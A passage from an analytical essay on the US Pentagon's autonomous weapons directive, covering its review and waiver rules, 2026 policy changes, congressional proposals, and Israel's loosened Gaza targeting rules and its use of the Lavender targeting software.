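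By this reasoning, even the 2024 Ukrainian test arguably involved human judgment, since people chose the area, the time and the mode. The human judgment standard therefore does little by itself to ensure that a person selects the targets. An American unit that wanted to use a weapon this way would still need a legal review and evidence that the weapon works as intended, because other parts of the directive require them.

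Horowitz would drop the language of loops because it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. The US government rejects "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer, for a similar reason. It makes an exception for nuclear weapons, promising in a 2022 policy to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending their use.

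According to Horowitz, many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 version of the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and such myths still slow their development. This misunderstanding may have held back the weapons more than the directive itself did, but it is a fragile safeguard because anyone can correct it by reading the directive.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must be approved twice, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must do so before fielding.

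Formal development comes after early research and prototyping, so engineers can build and test an autonomous prototype without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A combat trial like Ukraine's would therefore probably count as fielding, even if the unit called it an experiment.

At the development stage, the officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. At the fielding stage, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Operators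 must also have adequate training and a display they can understand, and lawyers must have completed their review.

Horowitz describes all this as a simple checklist based on existing rules. If so, the senior review mainly adds a second look by officials outside the service that wants the weapon. That can still matter, because a service that has spent years on a weapon may judge its test results generously.

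The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or installations with people in them, against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
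- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can therefore use their automatic modes for local defence without senior review.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 version, and its limits are vague. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that much depends on the meaning of "defending". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies. Since an enemy could attack the robot, its owners could give it an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them,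 because tanks are equipment even though people sit inside.

The 2023 version also makes it harder for a weapon to miss the review by accident. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, explains that the Pentagon's purchasing process previously had no step that required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review. Officials who decide that a weapon is exempt should now document the decision before formal development and again before fielding. If someone later turned on an autonomous mode in an exempt drone, investigators could at least look up how its sponsors had claimed it would be used.

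### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must be designed not to select and attack new targets | No such clause, but a weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs senior review unless another exemption applies |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those defending crewed platforms from on board, or crewed installations | Also those operating remotely over a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
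| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Who may request a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Any one of four officials, joined by "or" |
| Legal review under a waiver | The waiver clause excludes it, so it must still take place | The waiver clause does not mention it, but a separate duty remains |

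The clause on lost communications was the closest either version came to requiring a technical lock on target selection. If jamming cut off a semi-autonomous drone, its design had to prevent it from attacking any target an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule still allowed the drone to finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, according to Just Security.

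A drone that broke the 2012 rule could still go to senior review. The 2023 directive sends a drone to the same review if its developers intend it to select and attack targets on its own when its communications are jammed. Deleting the 2012 rule therefore changes little for such a drone.

The change between the 2012 and 2023 versions matters more for a drone whose software can select targets but whose users do not intend it to. Under the 2012 version, designers had to make sure that the drone would not attack new targets if its communications link broke. Under the 2023 version, the exemption depends on what the drone's users intend. Other parts of the 2023 version still provide some protection. A weapon must still stop or consult its operator if it cannot complete an attack as intended, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that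 designers must guard against. But a rule based on the commander's intentions gives little protection if the commander wants the drone to attack on its own.

The waiver lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, lift the requirement for senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls it an "escape clause from the approval process entirely". Under the 2012 clause, the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs could request a waiver. The word "and" suggests that all three had to join the request, in which case any of them could block it by refusing. Since 2023, any one of the three reviewing under secretaries or the Vice Chairman can request a waiver alone, so an official who thinks the weapon is unsafe can object but cannot stop the request from reaching the Deputy Secretary.

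The 2023 waiver clause dropped the 2012 clause's exception for the legal review, but this change is probably smaller than it looks. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 version separately requires the military services to ensure that lawyers review any weapon they intend to buy or modify, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph. A waiver today therefore removes the senior officials' duty to check that the legal review is complete, but the services must still carry out the review.

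### A commander under attack

Suppose an American brigade is under attack and has drones that the Pentagon fielded as semi-autonomous weapons. Operators select every target, but the software also includes a mode that lets the drones search an area and attack armoured vehicles on their own. Enemy jamming starts to cut the operators off from the drones, and the brigade commander wants to use that mode.

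A combatant commander is the senior officer responsible for American forces in a region or for a particular function. Paragraph 2.12.c requires these commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval under paragraph 1.2.c, so neither the brigade commander nor the combatant commander can authorise the change.

An exemption might apply if the brigade used the drones differently. Intercepting enemy drones flying at its base, while an operator could still stop the brigade's own drones, would probably qualify as local defence. Searching for tanks several kilometres away is much harder to describe that way. The jamming is also a problem, because an operator who has lost contact with the drones can no longer supervise them. However, the directive's definition depends on whether the weapon was *designed* to let an operator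 intervene, and does not cover what happens if the link fails. Breaking Defense reads the 2023 exemption for networked defences as allowing a weapon to keep firing when its network is down and nobody is on site.

If no exemption applies, paragraph 1.2.c requires the approvals described above. Although the brigade's drones are already in service, a weapon modified to act autonomously counts as a new case and needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. Four senior officials in Washington must approve it, two of them twice. They would want test results that the brigade may not have.

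Paragraph 4.2 provides a quicker route, in which one of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review for urgent military need, and the Deputy Secretary decides alone. The combatant commander cannot make the request and would first have to persuade one of the four, most likely the Vice Chairman. The directive does not define "urgent military need", require evidence of it or set an expiry date for the waiver. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver but does not need Congress's permission.

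No public record shows how long a waiver takes. The decision could presumably take a few phone calls. The legal review might take longer, although the Pentagon has been trying to speed up such reviews. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also allows interim approvals if testing points to low or manageable risk. It does not apply to drones that hunt tanks, but its deadline gives a rough idea of how fast the department thinks lawyers can work in an urgent case, and 10 days would be too slow to help a brigade that might lose its position overnight.

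On paper, the waiver leaves all testing requirements in place. It covers Section 4, which sets out the senior review, and paragraph 1.2.c, but not Section 3, which requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Section 3 also calls for tailored testing of each new "operating state" after the initial operational tests, as directed by the Pentagon's testing chief. The waiver removes the requirement for senior officials to verify that the testing was adequate before the weapon goes into use.

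In practice, the waiver could mean skipping the tests. A brigade under fire cannot run a realistic trial, and the waiver removes the need for signatures from officials who might have refused to sign without results. Testers could try to satisfy Section 3 with a short trial elsewhere, since the phrase "appropriate and tailored" leaves them some discretion. If that took too long, the Deputy Secretary might be able to change the requirement, since a Deputy Secretary approved both versions of the directive.

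The legal review may also have a gap. Paragraph 2.9.c applies when a service intends to acquire, procure or modify a weapon. If the autonomous mode was already in the software, a lawyer could argue that turning it on does not modify the weapon. The brigade would still have to obey the law of war and its rules of engagement, but those govern how it uses the drone and do not require anyone to examine the mode beforehand.

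The brigade commander could also ignore the whole process. If the mode is available on the operator's screen, the crew can select it in seconds, and the directive does not require a lock to stop them. It does require clear procedures for turning functions on and off, which are sensible for a weapon that malfunctions but also make an unauthorised change easier. The services are supposed to monitor weapons after fielding, but the Government Accountability Office's survey suggests that some project officials do not know whether anyone will. The services might therefore discover an unauthorised use only if the drone kept a log or the attack went visibly wrong.

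### What is known about reviews and waivers

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

The first explanation seems more likely. The directive exempted the main autonomous weapons already in service, which were defensive, and the Congressional Research Service wrote at the time that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. Officials who believed the directive prohibited such weapons would have had little reason to propose one. So the 2019 statement is not good evidence that the review stopped anything, although the prospect of a review may have discouraged some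 projects from starting.

The Pentagon became less open after the 2023 revision. At a briefing that January, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review under the old version, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in August a senior Pentagon expert said "we have started that process" but would not give details because they were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the new review, but the remark could also refer to preparatory work. In September, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and gave no reason.

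Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive. Just Security wrote the following month that there were no reports of the United States fielding offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. It mentioned one project that might eventually produce such weapons, an effort called Whiplash to build autonomous armed jet skis.

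No waiver appears in this public record. The department may never have granted one, or it may have kept it secret. A waiver should leave a record inside the Pentagon, since one official has to request it and another has to grant it, but for most of the directive's history nobody outside had a right to see that record.

### Would commanders misuse the waiver?

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, considers the directive inadequate. In an analysis written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it objects that officials can waive the senior review and that nobody has explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. It also argues that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure", and that deleting several references to "control" shifts attention away from the physical ability to stop a weapon. A Pentagon official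 told campaigners that the department had dropped one such reference for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

The group wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also wants a national law and a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control. The directive prohibits neither. It allows autonomous weapons that target people if they pass the senior review, which the Deputy Secretary can waive in cases of urgent military need.

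A defender of the directive can reply that commanders have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, above all the fear of hitting their own soldiers. Horowitz argues that the review helps because soldiers who might hesitate to use an autonomous weapon will trust it more if they know it has passed. In a letter to Hegseth that discussed the planned update, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire against American and allied troops (Gallego, 2026).

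The history of Patriot partly supports this reply. Commanders restricted the batteries in 2003 without waiting for a change in policy. But they did so only after people had died, and more than a decade after Hawley had warned the Army about the software, which suggests that commanders who want a reliable weapon can still misjudge whether they have one.

Their self-interest also does little to protect foreign civilians far behind enemy lines. It may not restrain a commander at all if he expects to lose the position anyway, which is when a request for a waiver is most likely. A commander with good test results can use them to seek ordinary approval, if there is time. A commander without them has more reason to ask for the waiver, even though the lack of results is also a reason to trust the weapon less.

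The review can also weaken without a waiver. Its officials must verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, but the division that helps teach those principles has few staff. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised the division to hire 10 people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ. The Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

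## Changes to American and British rules in 2026, and the response in Congress

The Pentagon can waive a rule for one weapon or rewrite it for all of them. In 2026 it revised its guidance on choosing targets, began revising Directive 3000.09 and sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Although American forces fought Iran that year, officials made these changes through ordinary memos and staff work, and none depended on a declared emergency.

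### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine describes how the American armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The public learned of it in June from a Bloomberg story, carried by NDTV, that was based on a review of the text. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and then discusses future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

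Human monitoring puts a person on the loop, like the crew of a Patriot battery in automatic mode. But "actions" is a broad word that can include targeting work done before anyone fires, such as software ordering a second look at a building. The sentence about completely autonomous systems is harder to read as limited to such preparatory work.

The chapter does not authorise anyone to use such a system. A weapon that chose its own targets would still fall under Directive 3000.09 and would need senior review unless exempt. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It says that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them, so it encourages officers to expect these systems before they have rules for using them.

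A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. That makes it less likely to have been a sudden reaction to the Iran war, although Bloomberg could not tell whether the war influenced the text. If the spokesperson is right, routine planning was enough to weaken the expectation that a person starts every attack.

The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Earlier editions have appeared online, some after freedom of information requests, but the latest public one dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the April text with the September 2024 edition it replaced. Without Bloomberg's report, only the government would have had a record of the change.

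The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply is about the present, so it does not contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes a possible future. The reply also leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical. Patriot and Phalanx can already select and attack targets in their automatic modes, so the claim about targets is true only if their software does not count as AI.

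A defence official went further, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Directive 3000.09 itself maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive contains no such requirement. A legislator who believes the official may think that the existing rule already does what a new law would do.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

President Trump signed the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Washington Post reporting summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). None appears to have followed by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. The Pentagon may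 have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but it published both earlier versions of the directive.

The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. The White House wants the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and wants systems that are reliable and controllable and have passed rigorous tests. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. The crew of a Patriot system in automatic mode has that ability, so a weapon could meet the definition without any person choosing its targets. The memorandum does not mention human judgment or a human in the loop, and its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

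The memorandum immediately rescinded the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in these systems. A president can thus withdraw a rule in a day and leave a gap until officials write a new one. The memorandum did not withdraw Directive 3000.09, which stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

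Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the order, and pointed out that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, noted that the 2023 version predates most of the recent growth in AI and could use some revision. He thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but doubted that the Pentagon could do a sweeping overhaul properly in that time, and warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". If the Pentagon did miss the deadline, it may be attempting a larger revision, or the work may just be late.

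In September, American and Russian diplomats reportedly pushed to delete several safeguards from a United Nations text on autonomous weapons, including human review of the targets an AI system had identified. According to Tan, the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of these safeguards. The administration may want to remove those provisions too, but the diplomacy is not strong evidence of this, because governments often refuse to promise other countries what they willingly require of their own forces.

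Outside experts have mostly argued about definitions. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, propose counting targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring more systems under the directive. That change alone would do little to bring a drone with an unused autonomous mode under senior review, because the exemption from review depends on how its users intend to operate it. To cover such drones, the Pentagon would have to base the exemption on what the weapon can do.

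Changing a few words can matter more than adding a new definition, as it did in 2023 when "and" became "or" in the waiver clause. A new exemption for weapons that lose their communications link could be just as short, and it would remove the senior review in the situation where commanders most want to let software choose targets.

Such an exemption would also be broader than a waiver, covering every weapon that fitted its terms, in peace as well as war. Nobody would need to request a waiver for those weapons, so Congress would receive no notice of one. Congress should still learn of the exemption itself, because Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, though it does not delay the change.

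The yearly review makes further changes easier. Bondar and Mande point out that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before, and that more than ten years passed between its first two versions. They welcome the new schedule because the technology changes quickly. The schedule would also give officials a regular chance to tighten the rules after an accident. But a military service that fails to get a weapon approved one year could lobby for a different rule the next, so the directive becomes a weaker obstacle in a long war than in a short one.

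### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has also told officials to decide faster. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, dated 28 September 2026, requires the people who approve requests to treat delay as an operational risk. Besides the 10-day limit on legal reviews, the memo requires every hurdle to have an owner, a deadline and a way to appeal to someone more senior. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify Hegseth's office.

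Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work, ExecutiveGov reports. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on 5 November. In it, he tells officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

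These rules give officials an incentive to approve weapons. An official who refuses must justify the decision in writing to an organisation whose job is to get the weapons into use. Published accounts mention no similar duty for an official who approves. If an approved weapon later hits the wrong aircraft, there will presumably be an investigation, but that is a distant possibility at the time of approval, while the paperwork for a refusal is due immediately. By contrast, the law on waivers requires officials to report when they skip a safeguard.

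There is a reasonable case for the memo. Unknown drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and getting permission to connect a tested system to military networks could take months. Interim approvals still depend on test results, and commanders must still weigh the danger of using a weapon against the danger of waiting. The memo leaves the existing rules on using counter-drone weapons in place and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, according to the department's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

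Most of the weapons it covers also give little reason for alarm about autonomy. They attack drones, usually near the people or sites they defend, and the directive already exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

The provision on reusing earlier work is riskier. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change has created a new risk, which seems sensible. But approvers must also use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up *comparable* decisions, and two uses can be less alike than they look on paper. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, was borrowed from a system for intercepting nuclear warheads.

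The November correction also changed the route for legal advice. Under the September text, a deputy general counsel assigned to the Pentagon's drone programmes would help coordinate reviews before fielding. The new version drops that provision and sends completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which may only reflect a reorganisation, but it gives the task force, which wants fast decisions, a larger part in handling the reviews.

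The memo does not apply to drones that hunt tanks or soldiers, so it removes no safeguards on those drones. It matters more as a possible model for the updated Directive 3000.09. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, and the directive is also self-imposed. If the updated version took the same approach to delay, a senior official with doubts about an autonomous weapon would have to justify waiting for more tests.

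The Pentagon's work on responsible AI has moved slowly. The Government Accountability Office found that 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that helps different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Officials said other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, had interfered. Officials from four parts of the department said they had faced problems during the break that more collaboration could have eased. The council does not approve weapons, so the break did not directly make any drone more autonomous.

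### Britain's rule on choosing targets

Britain may be reconsidering its rule that people choose targets. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian article on 72news.ru about the American doctrine, cites a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war.

How big a change this would be depends on what counts as choosing. Britain's Brimstone missile can already search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, so a rule that permitted only this would mostly describe existing practice. Allowing software to choose which people to attack would be a much larger change.

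The British rule is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, so ministers could change it without a vote, much as the Pentagon can change its directive. Parliament could question them about the change only if they announced it or somebody disclosed it.

### What Congress requires, and what it might require

Congress has so far concentrated on finding out what the Pentagon does. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The law does not prevent or delay the waiver, and Congress might not learn of it until after weeks of fighting.

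The notice could still have some effect beforehand, because an official who knows that a committee will read about a waiver may ask for better evidence before requesting one. Members who dislike what they read can hold hearings or withhold money. The notice works best if it gives the committee enough detail to judge the decision, and less well if it is classified, because members then cannot discuss it openly. The duty to notify does not cover cases where a crew switches on an autonomous mode without permission, since nobody has granted a waiver.

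A Senate committee has proposed stronger rules in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the vote in July. According to NOTUS, the bill would ban the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests.

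The nuclear provision comes closest to preventing the removal of a safeguard. It forbids one identifiable act, and the Pentagon could not lawfully waive it unless the statute allowed it to. An officer ordered to hand the decision to software would have a clear legal reason to refuse, although the provision would not physically stop anyone.

The provision on planning attacks is much weaker. It uses the directive's phrase about human judgment, which would be harder to delete once it was in law, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not spell out what that judgment would look like. Even the drones in the 2024 Ukrainian test might comply. "Plan" could also be too narrow, because a drone that picks a lorry in flight is arguably carrying out a plan made earlier.

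A law meant to keep weapons semi-autonomous would have to require an operator to select each target or specific target group. It would also need an exception for defences like Phalanx, which cannot always wait for an operator. The difficult part would be writing that exception so that a drone searching for tanks several kilometres away did not qualify as a defence.

The testing provisions would more reliably slow the removal of safeguards. The Pentagon can now relax its testing rules by amending the directive, but it would need Congress to change a statute. Under the statute, a commander who wanted to use an untested autonomous mode would face a legal obstacle even if everyone in the Pentagon approved. The incident reports would only record what had happened, but they could reveal uses that a waiver notice misses, if the unit reported them honestly.

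The bill's human judgment provisions are proposals, and the final bill could drop or reword them. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and in early December the Pentagon was still seeking additions to that year's defence legislation, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

Their supporters have different worries. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argues that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Horowitz is less worried about the updated directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The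 law he has in mind might not require much change, because he interprets human judgment broadly.

### The objections to a law

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. This is a good objection to a law that specifies sensors, software or test methods, but a weaker one to a rule about who selects the target, because that question stays the same when the software improves. Congress also normally passes a defence act every year, so it could correct a statute about as often as NSPM-11 tells the Pentagon to review the directive. A more serious disadvantage is that a dispute over another part of the bill could delay an urgent correction.

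Rounds also said that American policy has to account for what adversaries bring to the battlefield. Bondar and Mande argue this more strongly in their CSIS paper, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every use of its autonomous weapons in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. If they are right, a strict law could leave American troops with worse weapons and less understanding of how enemy weapons behave.

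But they propose experimenting in training and exercises, which the directive already permits without the senior approval needed for fielding. Their argument is therefore a better case for more testing than for dropping human target selection in combat. It is a stronger objection to a law that makes no exception for defence against mass attacks.

The third objection is constitutional. A White House lawyer could argue that because the president is commander in chief, Congress may not tell commanders how to fight a battle. NSPM-11 already lists "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command" as an aim of AI policy. Congress has a good reply, because the Constitution also lets it fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Its position is probably strongest on what the Pentagon may buy and weakest on which mode a brigade uses under attack.

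That favours rules that apply before a war. For example, Congress could refuse to fund drones with an unsupervised mode, so a commander would have no such mode to switch on until engineers wrote new software. It could also require a record of every change of mode, which would not stop a commander but would make an unauthorised change easier to discover. Both rules would be harder for a president to set aside in a crisis than an instruction about how to fight, because the equipment would already be in the field.

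The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will test Congress's influence. Hegseth announced in September that the command would bring together the military's drone efforts, and the Pentagon wants it to start operating by 1 October 2027. It would have powers similar to those of a military service, including over purchasing. Depending on how the Pentagon divides the work, the organisation that wants to use an autonomous weapon might also buy it and arrange its tests, leaving fewer outsiders to object.

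Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), and Defense Daily describes support for it in the defence bill as tenuous. The officials running the project have prepared for a refusal. They wrote in a memo of 30 November that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could not give himself new legal powers, but he could delegate many of the ones he has. Congress would then have to pass a law to stop him, and the president could veto it.

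## Israel's targeting rules after 7 October 2023

Israel's military loosened its targeting rules within hours on 7 October 2023, whereas the Pentagon's rule changes of 2026 took months of memos and staff work. Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages in the attack. By early afternoon, while soldiers were still fighting the gunmen inside Israel, commanders had changed who could approve an air strike in Gaza and how many civilians it could put at risk. Commanders could change these limits with an order because they were procedural controls.

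### The orders of October 2023

The most detailed account comes from a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose or approve targets. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the first order from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, even if the target was a junior Hamas member whom the military would have ignored in earlier wars. AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* explains that officers could now approve an attack on such a man at home among his relatives and neighbours, instead of only when he was alone outside.

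| When | How many civilians officers could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier operations in Gaza | Usually none; sometimes up to 5 per strike, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's approval |
| 8 October, 10.50 p.m. | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | Half the previous number in strikes on low-ranking targets |

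IDF sources told the newspaper that the daily limit was a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached the limit. After it was removed, officers could approve as many strikes as they considered lawful, so its removal may have mattered as much as the first order.

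A senior officer said the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and feared that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, would invade from the north. The military wanted thousands of strikes in a short time and had too few senior commanders to consider and approve each one. It did not face the deadline of seconds that a Patriot crew does, because a junior fighter asleep at home is not an immediate threat.

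The limit of 20 also depended on an estimate of how many civilians were near the target. The IDF often based this estimate on mobile phone use across a wide area, whereas in earlier operations it had usually watched the particular building. If the estimate was too low, an officer could obey the limit and still approve a strike that killed far more than 20 civilians.

Two attempts to kill the same man illustrate the change. In 2014, before bombing the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the IDF telephoned his neighbours and gave a warning known as a "roof knock". Everyone left, including al-Najjar, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 the IDF bombed a house he was visiting without any warning. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby.

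The IDF began tightening the rules that November, amid international outrage, but they remained far looser than before the war. The exact times of the first two orders probably come from the documents, while the explanations for them come from interviews. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed and said its methods had consistently been lawful. The change itself is therefore well established for a secret order. The public did not learn of the 1 p.m. order for almost 15 months.

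### Lavender and the 20-second check

The new rules allowed so many strikes that the IDF used up its pre-war list of targets within days. To find more, it relied heavily on AI. It had first used an AI planning system called Fire Factory in combat in Gaza in 2021, according to IEMed (2025). Another tool, Habsora or "the Gospel", suggested buildings and other objects for intelligence analysts to look at, and Lavender similarly suggested people.

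In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the Israeli military's Lavender software in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. In a later +972 podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says that Lavender gave each of Gaza's more than two million residents a score for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that the military chose a cut-off and treated everyone above it as a member.

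Lavender marked tens of thousands of people in this way. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right about 90 per cent of the time, according to Ynet. About two weeks into the war, the military gave blanket approval for its use, according to the part of Abraham's article reproduced by iSideWith. Officers no longer had to find out why the software had marked someone or examine the underlying intelligence. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man, according to Longreads (2024).

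At that speed, one officer could approve 180 names an hour, or 10,000 in about 56 hours. If 10 per cent were wrong, the list would include 1,000 people who were not fighters. A check that rejected only women would leave every wrongly marked man on the list. The Conversation reports that another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family. Under the rule of 7 October, one mistaken identity could therefore lead an officer to approve a strike expected to kill up to 21 civilians and no fighter.

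The true error rate may have been higher or lower than 10 per cent, depending on whom the checkers counted as a member. Abraham says that some people the military targeted as junior militants worked for Hamas's civilian administration. Six officers told The New York Times that Israeli databases of suspects sometimes contained outdated information, so a list that was 90 per cent right in October could have become less accurate as people changed phones and moved.

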